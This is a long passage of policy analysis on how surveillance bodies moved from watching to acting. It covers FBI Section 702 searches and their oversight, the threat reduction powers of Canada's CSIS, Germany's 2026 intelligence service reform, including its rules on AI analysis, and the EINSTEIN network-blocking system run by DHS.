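Later attorneys general rewrote the guidelines. In 2002, after the 11 September attacks, John Ashcroft let agents visit public events and search the internet to detect terrorism, even when they did not suspect a crime. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created a type of inquiry called the assessment, which agents can open with an authorised purpose but no factual grounds for suspecting anybody. They can then interview people, use informants and follow someone in public. Mukasey let congressional staff read a draft, and several senators asked for changes or more time, but he did not need Congress's approval.

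The *New York Times* reported in 2011 that agents had opened about 82,000 assessments in two years and found grounds for a more intensive investigation in about 3,300 of them, or 4 percent. A low yield is to be expected from a tool for checking weak leads, but it also means that agents looked into many people and found no reason to investigate them further.

The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2010 that an FBI agent had gone to an antiwar rally in Pittsburgh in 2002 mainly because it was a slow day at work. Bureau staff later falsely said he had been looking for a particular terrorism suspect, and the FBI's director repeated this to the Senate. Congress knew the rules because the changes to the guidelines were public, but it depended on the Bureau, and eventually on the inspector general, to learn how agents applied them.

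### From wiretap warrants to Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get a court's approval for foreign intelligence wiretaps. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the basic rule that the government must show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consider applications for these wiretaps in secret and usually hear only from the government.

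After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush ordered some surveillance outside this system, and the *New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005. Congress passed a temporary law in 2007 and replaced it in 2008 with Section 702, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target.

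An American's email can reach an FBI agent in five steps.

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want. The court approves the certification and its procedures for up to a year.
2. Analysts choose foreign targets and the phone numbers or email addresses that they use. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.
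3. Companies hand over the targets' messages, including those to and from Americans.
4. The FBI receives only the data that relates to its own open national security investigations. In 2025 this covered about 3 percent of targets, which works out at some 10,600.
5. An agent searches the data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

The government describes the last step as a search of information it already lawfully holds. Nobody may target an American. But the FBI can investigate and arrest Americans, and it can look for their messages without showing a judge any reason to suspect them. Until 2021, its computer systems also included Section 702 data in searches by default, so an agent looking up a name for some other reason could search intercepted messages by failing to change a setting.

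### Counting the searches

For years, the FBI resisted publishing the number of searches, and it first published the figure in 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The table gives the FBI's counts for years that run from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Every search |
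| 2022 | About 204,000 | Every search |
| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | Distinct search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Distinct search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Distinct search terms, some searches missing |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Distinct search terms, some searches missing |

The figure for 2021 is a poor measure of how many Americans the FBI was investigating. As PCLOB explains, nearly all of the 3.2 million searches in the first half of that year came from a few large batches that one user ran to look for possible victims of a Russian hacking campaign. In summer 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that agents had to opt in to Section 702 data, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches. Searches fell by 93 percent in the second half of the year, but the end of the hacking searches accounts for much of the drop.

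With 2022 recounted by the new method, searches still fell by about half, to 57,094 in 2023. This suggests a real decline, although Just Security attributes the drop to the change in method. None of these figures gives the number of people, because one American can account for several search terms, such as a name and two email addresses.

The surveillance court had found misuse well before the public had any totals. Lawfare describes opinions, declassified in October 2019, in which the court found that the FBI had not complied with its rules for handling and searching the data. In an opinion released in 2023, the court described searches for 133 people whom police had arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. It also described a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, in which only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify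 their use. Agents had also searched for people connected with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopaedia article, quotes senior officials who blamed "confusion among the workforce" for such errors.

Confusion plausibly explains many of these searches, given how the systems worked. That is only partly reassuring, because the targets included protesters and political donors, the kinds of people the Church Committee had found in the Bureau's files.

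### What the 2024 amendments changed

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The Act instead required FBI agents to write down their reasons and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching the collected data for an American. It also banned most searches aimed only at finding evidence of a crime, and required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American within 180 days. The FBI had already adopted most of these rules since 2021, and the Act made them law.

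Recorded compliance is now high. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) found that the widespread improper searches of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped. PCLOB puts the first-year compliance rate at 98.66 percent. Some witnesses worried that agents were now avoiding searches they should run because of the paperwork and the risk of discipline. However, searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed this to operational need and agents' growing familiarity with the rules, but had not formally studied the reasons.

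The same Act widened surveillance by adding drug trafficking to the permitted subjects and expanding the range of companies that the government can compel to help. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) called the change to the range of companies a "radical expansion". The government told PCLOB that it had used the new definition narrowly, as it had promised Congress.

The Act also called for procedures that allow agencies to check every foreigner applying to travel to the United States. The NSA already searched Section 702 data for travellers' links to terrorism, and in 2024 the court allowed it to search for links to drug trafficking as well. It passes what it finds to the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which decide whom to admit. The NSA's part still looks like monitoring because it does not refuse anyone entry, but a match can lead those departments to exclude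 the traveller.

The compliance figures also left out some searches for Americans. Since 2014 one of the FBI's main systems had included a "participants filter". After searching for a foreign target's messages, an agent could pick one of the target's contacts from a menu and read only that person's messages. If the contact was an American, this amounted to a search for an American, but the system required no reason or approval and kept no record. Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that using it counted as a search. The FBI switched it off, then brought it back with the usual prompts and records.

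PCLOB thought the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages the first search had already returned. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, likewise described the filter as a way to narrow a search. Just Security objected that nobody knows how many searches for Americans the FBI ran in 2024 or 2025, or whether they were lawful. Both points are right. An agent who had already retrieved a target's messages learned little more by filtering them, but the first search would often have been for a foreigner and so needed no advance approval. The agent could then use the filter to single out an American without the approval Congress had just required by law.

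The problem seems to have spread beyond that tool. In March 2026 the court approved another year of surveillance but objected to filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to *Senators* (2026), a summary of *WIRED*'s reporting. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court had ordered agencies to re-engineer the filters. The government had 180 days, until 13 September, to publish the ruling but had not done so by late October. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff called the delay illegal, and EPIC, a privacy group, sued to get the ruling.

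### The law lapsed and collection continued

Section 702 has always had a sunset clause. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that each renewal set a new expiry date and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law. Approaching deadlines also prompt disclosure. PCLOB published its latest report less than three weeks before the law's 20 April 2026 expiry date, and Congress requested the inspector general's review when it last renewed the law.

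This time Congress could agree only on short extensions, the last of which ran to 12 June. In early June negotiators seemed close to a three-year renewal with moderate reforms (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Then President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who supported the programme refused to renew it while he was due to take the post. Trump tied his support for an extension to election legislation (ASA, *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*). On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against a short extension, with 19 Republicans opposing it (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

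The government could keep collecting because the law that created Section 702 also keeps existing court orders and directives to companies in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The surveillance court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. Companies keep their legal protection while the directives are in force, though some lawmakers feared that companies had lost it and would stop cooperating. In 2008, the court enforced directives under an earlier law that had expired. Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to McDaniel.

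If Congress does nothing, the government will need an individual court order for each target once the certifications run out. Two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, have already asked the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. If the statute ends, some surveillance could therefore rest on presidential orders again, as it did before 2007.

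In November supporters tried to attach the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act before the newly elected Congress took its seats, because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose the plan. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no later decision.

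A sunset clause gives Congress leverage, since it has won new rules at most renewals. The clause is much less effective at ending a program. A government that renews its certifications shortly before the deadline can continue for most of another year, and lawmakers who know this have less reason to reach a deal. Both parties also used the deadline to bargain in disputes that had little to do with searches for Americans.

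### Whether the FBI should need a warrant

Supporters of a warrant rule argue that the government would need a judge's approval to target an American's messages directly, so it should not be able to avoid that requirement by searching messages it collected by targeting the other person in the conversation. In *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that Congress should add a warrant rule or let the law expire. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that searching the collected messages for an American's is a separate event from collecting them under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The trial court in the same case later ruled the searches unconstitutional.

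Opponents answer that the government already holds the data lawfully. Three appeals courts have accepted that agencies may collect Americans' messages without a warrant when they target a foreigner. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares complaints about "warrantless" searches to complaints about an unlicensed microwave oven, since the law requires no licence for one. The comparison holds only if the Constitution doesn't require a warrant to search messages that were lawfully collected without one, which is the point in dispute.

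The practical objections are about speed and volume. Just Security points out that most proposals would let agents check, before applying for a warrant, whether an American had been in contact with a target, and that government statistics imply this would remove 62 to 98 percent of applications. At those rates, the 7,413 search terms of 2025 would have led to about 150 to 2,800 applications. The true number could be higher because the count is incomplete, but it is far below the hundreds of thousands that once made a warrant requirement look unworkable.

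Probable cause is a more serious difficulty. An agent who wants to warn the victim of a foreign hacking campaign has no reason to suspect the victim of anything, and an agent with a first lead may not have enough evidence to satisfy a judge. ODNI estimates that in 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the American being searched for, and 3,934 for people who were already targets or subjects of an investigation. Reform bills usually include exceptions for emergencies and for protecting victims, so the hard cases are early leads that fit neither. PCLOB has seen evidence that searches for Americans helped avert threats to life, but the public cannot check how many of those searches a warrant rule would have blocked.

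### The watchdog that lost its members

PCLOB gave the first full unclassified account of Section 702 in 2014. It had also begun to look at AI, with a public forum on its use in counterterrorism in July 2024 and a staff review of face recognition at airport checkpoints, published in May 2025. Its remit is limited to counterterrorism, so it could not have examined AI in welfare or ordinary policing.

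In January 2025 Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, too few for the quorum needed to approve new projects. Staff could still publish the 2026 report on Section 702 because the full Board had authorised the work in December 2024, but no quorum voted on its findings. The Board lost its quorum as agencies were adopting AI tools that can search and summarise intercepted messages far faster than an analyst.

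Section 702 surveillance drifted into action mainly by passing information to a body that could act on it, and a technical default made searching that information almost automatic. Congress created the collection power in 2008, the surveillance court approved the FBI's search procedures, and the FBI designed the systems. Congress could first read a full public account of the searches after six years, and a count of them after 14. The participants filter ran for ten years before Justice Department reviewers, rather than Congress, noticed it.

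## Canada and Germany: parliaments that let intelligence services act

Congress wrote its covert action rule after American agencies had acted in secret for decades. Canada and Germany tried to avoid the problem by creating intelligence services that could only collect and report information. Their parliaments later voted in public to let these services act, Canada's in 2015 and Germany's in November 2026. Canadians and Germans could therefore read and argue about the new powers before anyone used them, a chance Americans never had with COINTELPRO.

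### The Canadian police scandals and the 1984 law

Before 1984 Canada's security intelligence agency was the Security Service, a branch of the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In October 1970 a separatist group, the Front de libération du Québec, kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister, and murdered the minister. Over the next few years Security Service officers repeatedly broke the law in their work against separatists and the radical left. In 1972 they burned down a barn to stop separatists from meeting American radicals there, and broke into the office of a left-wing news agency in Montreal to take its files. In January 1973 they secretly copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal party that sought independence through elections. They also opened mail illegally and issued a fake communiqué in the separatists' name.

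Parliament learned of this mostly by accident. In 1976 Robert Samson, a former RCMP officer on trial over a bombing, testified that he had done worse things for the force. The break-in at the news agency then became public. In June 1977 the minister responsible, Francis Fox, told Parliament that it was an isolated case. More allegations followed, and in July the government appointed a commission of inquiry led by a judge, David McDonald. By October Fox also had to tell the House of Commons about the Parti Québécois operation.

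The McDonald Commission, which published its main findings in 1981, recommended a separate civilian agency "with no mandate to counter threats", according to the Government of Canada's *CSIS ACT diagnostique*. Parliament created that agency, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), in 1984. The service could investigate threats and advise the government, but could collect information only as far as "strictly necessary" and share it only with government bodies. If it found a bomber, it had to tell the police. Parliament also set up a committee to review the service's work.

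The separation caused problems. In June 1985 a bomb destroyed Air India Flight 182 and killed 329 people. CSIS had been listening to the main suspect's phone calls before the attack, but it erased most of the recordings, which hampered the police investigation. A public inquiry in 2010 criticised the two agencies for working together badly.

In 2010, the review committee reported that CSIS sometimes went beyond watching and used its investigations to disrupt threats, for instance by letting people know that it was watching them. The committee asked for guidelines. The law passed in 2015 gave a legal basis to some of what officers were already doing.

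### The 2015 law and its limits

In October 2014 two attackers, acting separately, each killed a Canadian soldier, and one of them then ran into the Parliament building in Ottawa with a rifle. Stephen Harper's government responded with a bill that let the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) reduce threats as well as investigate them. Its supporters argued that an officer could ask a young extremist's parents what he was planning but had no clear authority to ask them to talk him out of it. Parliament passed the bill as the Anti-terrorism Act in June 2015. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency's *Review of CSIS Threat Reduction Measures (Review of 2021)* (2025) calls the new power "an unprecedented departure" from the service's traditional role.

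The law doesn't precisely define a threat reduction measure, so CSIS defined it as an operational measure whose principal purpose is to reduce a threat to Canada's security. The law does require CSIS to have reasonable grounds to believe that the threat exists, which is a higher standard than suspicion. The measure must be reasonable and proportional, and CSIS must consult other federal departments that might be able to deal with the threat instead. CSIS also needs a judge's warrant if the measure would limit a right in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms or would otherwise break Canadian law.

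Critics objected most to the warrant. Judges often decide whether a search is reasonable and so complies with the Charter, but the 2015 wording apparently let a judge authorise CSIS to breach the Charter. Parliament amended the law in 2019 to require every measure to comply with the Charter. The amendments also banned CSIS from torturing or detaining anyone, and from destroying property if doing so would endanger someone. The law already banned killing or injuring people, obstructing justice and violating someone's sexual integrity. CSIS must now notify NSIRA, which Parliament also created in 2019, after carrying out each measure.

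### Messaging, leveraging and interference

The Foreign Interference Commission's *Overview of Foreign Interference Threat Reduction Measures 2015*, from a public inquiry into foreign meddling in Canadian politics, divides the measures into three categories. CSIS rarely describes real cases, but an invented one shows how the categories differ. Suppose CSIS has good grounds to believe that a man in Toronto is sending money to an armed group abroad.

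- *Messaging* means giving information to the subject to influence his behaviour. An officer might visit the man and tell him that CSIS knows about the transfers, in the hope that he will stop.
- *Leveraging* usually means giving information to someone else who can act on it. CSIS might tell the man's bank about the transfers, and the bank might then close his account.
- *Interference* means that CSIS directly affects what the subject can do. It might divert the payment itself, which would require a warrant because taking control of someone's money is otherwise illegal.

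Leveraging is an agency's official method of giving information to a third party that can act on it. The commission notes that the third party acts "at their discretion and pursuant to their own authorities". In the example, the man loses his account, but CSIS may not need a warrant because the bank makes the decision.

How freely the bank can decide depends on the circumstances. If an intelligence service tells a bank that a customer is funding violence, the bank can't easily check the claim, and would look reckless if it ignored a correct warning. If it closes the account by mistake, it loses one customer. In a 2020 review, NSIRA said that CSIS should consider more carefully whether a third party might be acting as its agent. The Charter binds the state, so its limits could also apply to a bank acting as the state's agent. In a review the following year, NSIRA examined how well CSIS had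 considered the harm that such disclosures could do to individuals.

### How often Canada has used the power

CSIS started slowly, but according to NSIRA it proposed nearly as many measures in 2018 as in the previous three years combined. Proposals fell slightly in 2019 and sharply in 2020, when CSIS carried out fewer measures than in any year since the first. They rose a little in 2021, the first year in which measures against ideologically motivated extremism outnumbered those against religiously motivated extremism.

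NSIRA's published report describes this trend without numbers, because the government redacted them, along with the graphs and nearly everything about what the measures involved. CSIS's *Operations and analysis*, part of its own account of 2025, reports 1 measure with a warrant and 15 without for that year. The Foreign Interference Commission counted 20 measures against foreign interference since 2015, none with a warrant.

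These are small numbers for a national intelligence service, although one measure can cover several operations. The FBI averaged roughly 158 approved COINTELPRO operations a year. The comparison is rough because the two agencies count different things, but it suggests that an agency with a power to disrupt won't always use it as much as possible. The legal conditions and the certainty of later review may have restrained CSIS. NSIRA also mentions the service's "culture of collection" and internal efforts to encourage more use of the power, so some officers may have preferred their old work of collecting intelligence.

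CSIS used a court-authorised measure for the first time in 2024, nine years after Parliament allowed such measures, according to NSIRA's *Annual Review of Select Canadian Security Intelligence Service Activities, 2024*. NSIRA recommended that CSIS set up a formal process for approving them. CSIS may have waited so long because it was careful, or because it could usually get what it wanted through messaging and leveraging, without going to a judge. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't tell which.

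### What the Canadian reviewers found

NSIRA closely examined three of the measures from 2021, none of which had a warrant. It found that all three complied with the Charter and with the law governing CSIS, and that each had a "rational link", meaning a logical connection, to the threat. This was an improvement on the finding of its 2020 review that CSIS had included some people in a measure without such a link.

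The third case, however, broke the minister's instructions. Until January 2021, government lawyers wrote a formal assessment of the legal risks of every proposed measure. CSIS then began requiring one only for proposals that met certain criteria. It decided that the third case met none of them, took the lack of an assessment to mean that the legal risk was low, and on that basis rated the whole measure as low risk. NSIRA found that the case had met at least one of the criteria, but it did not conclude that the measure was unlawful.

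The other faults mostly involved paperwork. In two of the three cases, officers missed a five-business-day deadline for reporting what they had done. When reviewers asked about a missing report on the outcome of the third case, CSIS sent one it had finished the day before. NSIRA called the missed deadlines minor but noted that late reports may be less accurate, and that CSIS needs to know whether one measure worked before it plans another.

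A more serious finding in NSIRA's 2024 review was that CSIS as a whole may have broken the law by failing to tell the responsible minister about potentially unlawful conduct by its employees, including possible Charter violations. In 2025, the director accepted a broader view of the duty to report. Parliament holds the minister to account for CSIS, but it can't do so for misconduct that CSIS never reported.

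NSIRA has unusually good access to CSIS records. Its staff took most of the documents directly from CSIS databases, whereas the Justice Department lawyers who examined COINTELPRO in 1974 relied on the FBI's summaries. But CSIS notifies NSIRA only after it has acted, so a review can't stop a bad measure. Review is also slow. Staff began collecting files on the 2021 measures in March 2022, and the public version of their report appeared in March 2025.

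### Germany's rule against a secret police

German law keeps intelligence services apart from the police under the *Trennungsgebot*, or separation requirement. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had both gathered information on opponents and arrested them. In April 1949 the Western Allies told the drafters of West Germany's constitution that the new federal government could set up an agency to collect information on subversion, as long as it had no police authority. West Germany founded its domestic service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), in 1950 and its foreign service, the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), in 1956. In East Germany the Stasi spied on people and imprisoned them until 1989, which gave Germans a second reason to value the rule.

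*Nachrichten-Dienst, Geheim-Polizei, Hilfs-Streitkraft* (Thiel, 2026) cites the legal scholar Christoph Gusy's explanation for separating intelligence services from police: an agency that knows almost everything should not be allowed to do everything, and vice versa. Scholars disagree about whether the constitution requires this separation or whether parliament could abolish it by ordinary law. The Constitutional Court settled part of the question in 2013, when it held that limits on passing data between intelligence services and police follow from each person's right to control the use of their own data.

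The rule had weakened long before 2026. Police and intelligence services share counterterrorism centres and databases, and parliaments have gradually given the police more powers to collect information secretly. Thiel considers it a bigger problem when intelligence services gain powers to intervene, because they may monitor people long before there is enough evidence of danger for the police to step in.

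In May 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the BND to intercept foreign communications in bulk without suspecting anyone in particular, but called this an exceptional power that only an agency without operational powers could have. The court accepted such broad collection because the BND couldn't act directly against the people whose communications it intercepted. The main safeguard then applied when the BND wanted to pass their data to the police or another body that could.

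### The 2023 ruling on police data analysis

Police forces posed the reverse problem, because they could already act and were gaining much better tools for finding information. Police in the state of Hesse used hessenDATA, a system built on software from the American company Palantir, to connect and search previously separate databases. A search could bring together case files, phone data and records of people who had only been witnesses or victims. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's.

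On 16 February 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled both states' provisions unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace the one it had. The police argued that they were only using data they already lawfully held. American officials make a similar argument about searching Section 702 data for an American's messages. The court accepted that police may use such software but held that the analysis is a separate intrusion, because combining records can reveal things about a person that no single record contains.

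The seriousness of the intrusion depends on what data the software uses and how it analyses them. If the law sets few limits on either, the police may use the software only when specific facts point to a danger to something especially important, such as a person's life or freedom. Narrower searches can have a lower threshold. The court also warned that self-learning systems can make it hard to trace how a result was produced or to detect an error in it.

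The ruling places a legal limit on analysis, the second of the four stages between a sensor and an effect, and that limit applies before anyone makes an arrest. It covered police forces, but any law that gives an intelligence service both powerful analysis and the ability to act raises similar questions.

### What the 2026 law lets each service do

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, voted for that combination on 13 November 2026, by 308 votes to 190 with 71 abstentions. The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) shows that all 308 votes in favour came from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left voted against, and nearly all the Greens who took part abstained.

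The table draws on Martin (2026), in *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers*, and beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026).

| | Domestic service (BfV) | Foreign service (BND) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New powers to act | Block or reroute data during a cyberattack, disable weapons or explosives, delete or falsify data kept for an attack, feed plotters false information | Hack foreign systems, shut down hostile servers, sabotage an adversary's supply chains |
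| Main limit | No force against people | No measures intended to endanger a person's life or physical safety |
| What needs advance approval | Hacking and active measures inside Germany | Hacking and active measures inside Germany |

The approval comes from the Independent Control Council, an oversight body with a court-like panel. The law doubles that panel from six members to twelve. BfV officers may also secretly enter a home, for example to copy data from a device or disable a weapon, but only under strict conditions and with advance approval. The BND also gains the power to enter homes in Germany. Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, report that a late amendment added a check before such entries, but they expect it to have little effect.

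It is less clear who outside the BND must approve sabotage abroad. According to *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (Schantz, 2026), a legal opinion on the ministry's July draft, the draft first required a finding that a foreign power's sustained and planned actions seriously endangered important German interests. The BND's president then had to order the type and extent of the measures. The American covert action rule leaves the decision to the country's president. Schantz also objected that the Control Council could review only the handling of personal data, so an operation to wreck a factory might largely escape its review.

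Both services get a legal basis for analysing large datasets with AI and for matching faces or other biometric features against images online. The government says AI will help them find threats more efficiently. Schantz thought the July draft's rules on this were much too simple because they covered data quality and training data inadequately, did not provide for review by the Control Council, and did not address the special problems of self-learning systems. The draft also allowed the software to assess how dangerous someone was. A late amendment to the final bill protects Germans' messages to chatbots from BND surveillance in the same way as messages to other people. This limits what the BND can collect but doesn't address how the services use AI.

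Schantz raised a still more serious concern, that the July draft appeared to let an AI system decide whether a cyberattack was under way, choose a response and carry it out. That would automate all four stages. The Bundestag voted on a later version of the bill, so his reading may not apply to the final law. But an attack can do its damage before an official has read the alert, so a power to block attacks creates a practical reason to remove the human check.

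When the Bundestag voted, the law still had to go to the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, and then to the federal president for signature. Only the text of the German law can therefore be assessed, because there is no record yet of how the services use it.

### The government's case

Bundesregierung's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*, a summary of the German cabinet's bill, says the services should intervene only against threats that bodies such as the police can't counter as effectively. Its example is a foreign server about to launch a cyberattack. German police have no authority abroad, and asking a hostile government to switch off the server is unlikely to work. Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, reports that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag it would be indefensible for the service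 to stand by in such a case.

The government cites real threats, such as plots against German arms executives and a drone carrying explosives at Leipzig/Halle airport. It also says that German authorities stopped several planned terrorist attacks in recent years only because foreign services, including American ones, gave them the decisive tip. This is a good argument for better intelligence collection, but it does little to show that Germany's own services need to act, since the authorities stopped those attacks once they had the information.

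Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt argued that if the BfV discovers a planned bombing, it should be able to defuse the explosive, swap it or tamper with it. The police can already seize a bomb, so his example is strongest where an open raid would warn the rest of a group or expose an informant. For the same reason, the case for the BND's power over foreign servers is stronger than the case for most of the BfV's powers at home. The Greens drew a similar distinction. Their member Konstantin von Notz said that the BND should be able to do some things it previously could not, but called Dobrindt's domestic plans excessive.

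### The constitutional objections

The civil liberties group GFF argues that the reform removes the justification for the services' loose surveillance rules. If the services may watch people at an early stage because they can't act against them, a service that can act should meet the stricter standards that apply to the police. GFF also warns that there will always be another "gap" to justify another power. Its first argument follows closely from the 2020 ruling. The government could answer it by limiting surveillance or by strictly separating the parts of a service that collect information from the parts that act, but either would make the new powers less useful.

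Schantz's other objections concern which body is responsible for what. The federal government's authority over the BND comes from its responsibility for foreign affairs, while preventing danger inside Germany is mainly the job of the states and their police. The government says that the BND has abilities the police lack. Schantz replies that the state should equip the body that already has the legal responsibility. He also points out that the draft's explanatory notes mentioned "kinetic" means, or physical force, in their discussion of emergency powers. If the BND used such force abroad, it could bypass the rule that the Bundestag must approve military operations.

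Benamor (2026), in *Verfassungsrechtliches Ballett*, is more open to a legal justification for the BND. He agrees that the reform breaks with the model of services that only handle information, but argues that the BND has a different constitutional footing because Germany depends on it to conduct foreign and security policy. A court could accept that argument and still reject much of what the BfV may do at home. Leisegang and Biselli report that experts expect the law to reach the Constitutional Court soon.

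Thiel asks who will control these powers later, since a party hostile to the constitution could win an election. This became a practical question in September 2026, when the AfD won 43.8 percent of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. States run their own domestic intelligence offices, which share data with the BfV. A late amendment lets the BfV restrict what it shares with a state office if there are concrete signs of a security risk. An AfD member called this a "Lex AfD", a law aimed at one party. The amendment may protect some files from a hostile state government, but it would not help if such a party took over the federal government and with it the BfV.

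The open vote also provided only limited scrutiny. The ministry gave outside experts ten days to comment on a 707-page draft, and the cabinet's version in August had 732 pages. The governing parties then agreed on almost 100 pages of amendments a few days before the final vote. Members of the Bundestag knew they were letting intelligence services act, but few can have had time to work out how all the provisions fit together.

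Both countries gave their intelligence services new legal powers, and Canada also uses leveraging, which passes information to bodies that can act. Each country's parliament made the change itself, so it knew about it immediately. Canada's Parliament has waited much longer to learn how CSIS uses its power, since the public review of the 2021 measures came more than three years after them. Parliament learned of the RCMP's illegal operations after about five years, from a former officer's testimony at his own trial.

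## EINSTEIN: a US network monitor that learned to block traffic

Germany's new law lets an intelligence service block data during a cyberattack. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has blocked attacks on civilian government networks since 2013 using EINSTEIN, a system that began as a traffic recorder. EINSTEIN affects only traffic to and from the government's own computers, so its mistakes do far less harm than a wrongful arrest. DHS also published much of the engineering, so readers can see exactly where monitoring turned into action.

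### Three versions of one system

In *EINSTEIN*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that now runs the system, compares the versions to security measures at a government site. EINSTEIN 1, from 2003, is like a camera that records the cars entering and leaving. EINSTEIN 2 adds an alarm that goes off when a car on a watch list arrives. EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated (E3A) was like a guard post that turned those cars away.

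EINSTEIN 1 records which computers connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. EINSTEIN 2 compares traffic with signatures, or patterns from known attacks, such as a string of code from a virus. CISA dates EINSTEIN 2's first use to 2008, while the Government Accountability Office's audit *Information Security* (2016) gives 2009. E3A, introduced in 2013, automated all four stages from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, although people still approved the list of threats in advance.

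Better detection alone would not have let EINSTEIN block traffic, because EINSTEIN 2 examines a copy of the traffic while the original continues to its destination. A sensor that works from a copy can at most signal both computers to close the connection, and the signal may arrive too late. To stop a message reliably, the equipment has to sit in the message's path, so that nothing gets through unless the equipment forwards it.

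DHS tested this arrangement with one agency and one internet provider. Under the plan in DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Initiative Three Exercise* (2010), the provider would pick out the agency's traffic by its internet addresses, divert it to a secure room, pass it through equipment that used NSA technology, and return it to its original route. The equipment could "affect redirected agency traffic in real time", which earlier versions of EINSTEIN could not do.

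DHS originally planned to install government equipment at the internet providers for the full system too. It dropped that plan in May 2012 because of the cost, according to GAO, and contracted the providers to do the blocking. DHS supplied them with indicators, such as the name of a malicious website, and the providers turned these into signatures. Some indicators were classified, so the providers ran the traffic through secure facilities called "Nests".

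### One malicious email under each version

Suppose an attacker emails an employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The attachment installs malware, which then contacts the attacker's server for instructions.

- With EINSTEIN 1, the sensor records the connection. A sample record that DHS published shows 10 packets and 600 bytes going to port 25, which mail servers use, over about 45 seconds. An analyst can tell that two computers exchanged mail but cannot see the subject or the attachment. The email arrives.
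- With EINSTEIN 2, the attachment may match a signature. The software then saves a copy and alerts an analyst, who decides whether the attack is real and warns the department. The email still arrives, and the employee may open it before the warning does.
- With E3A, the provider scans the email before delivery and can quarantine it for up to 30 days. If the email gets through and the employee opens it, the malware has to look up the address of the attacker's server. When that server is on DHS's list, the provider returns the address of a harmless "sinkhole" server instead, and the malware gets no instructions.

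If nobody has seen the attack before, there is no signature to match, and the email will probably arrive under all three versions.

### A secret directive and a late law

President George W. Bush ordered the change in January 2008 in a classified directive, NSPD-54/HSPD-23, which told DHS to deploy sensors for both detecting and preventing intrusions. The Senate's homeland security committee held a closed hearing on it that March. The Obama administration published a summary of the wider cybersecurity plan in 2010, but EPIC had to sue for the directive itself, which the government released in June 2014, after blocking had begun.

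The public learned more from DHS's privacy impact assessments, which explain what personal information a system handles and how the agency will protect it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires these assessments for new or substantially changed systems, as Route Fifty's *DHS releases new details on Einstein 3 intrusion prevention pilot* explains. DHS published its assessment of the pilot in March 2010 and kept a fuller version classified.

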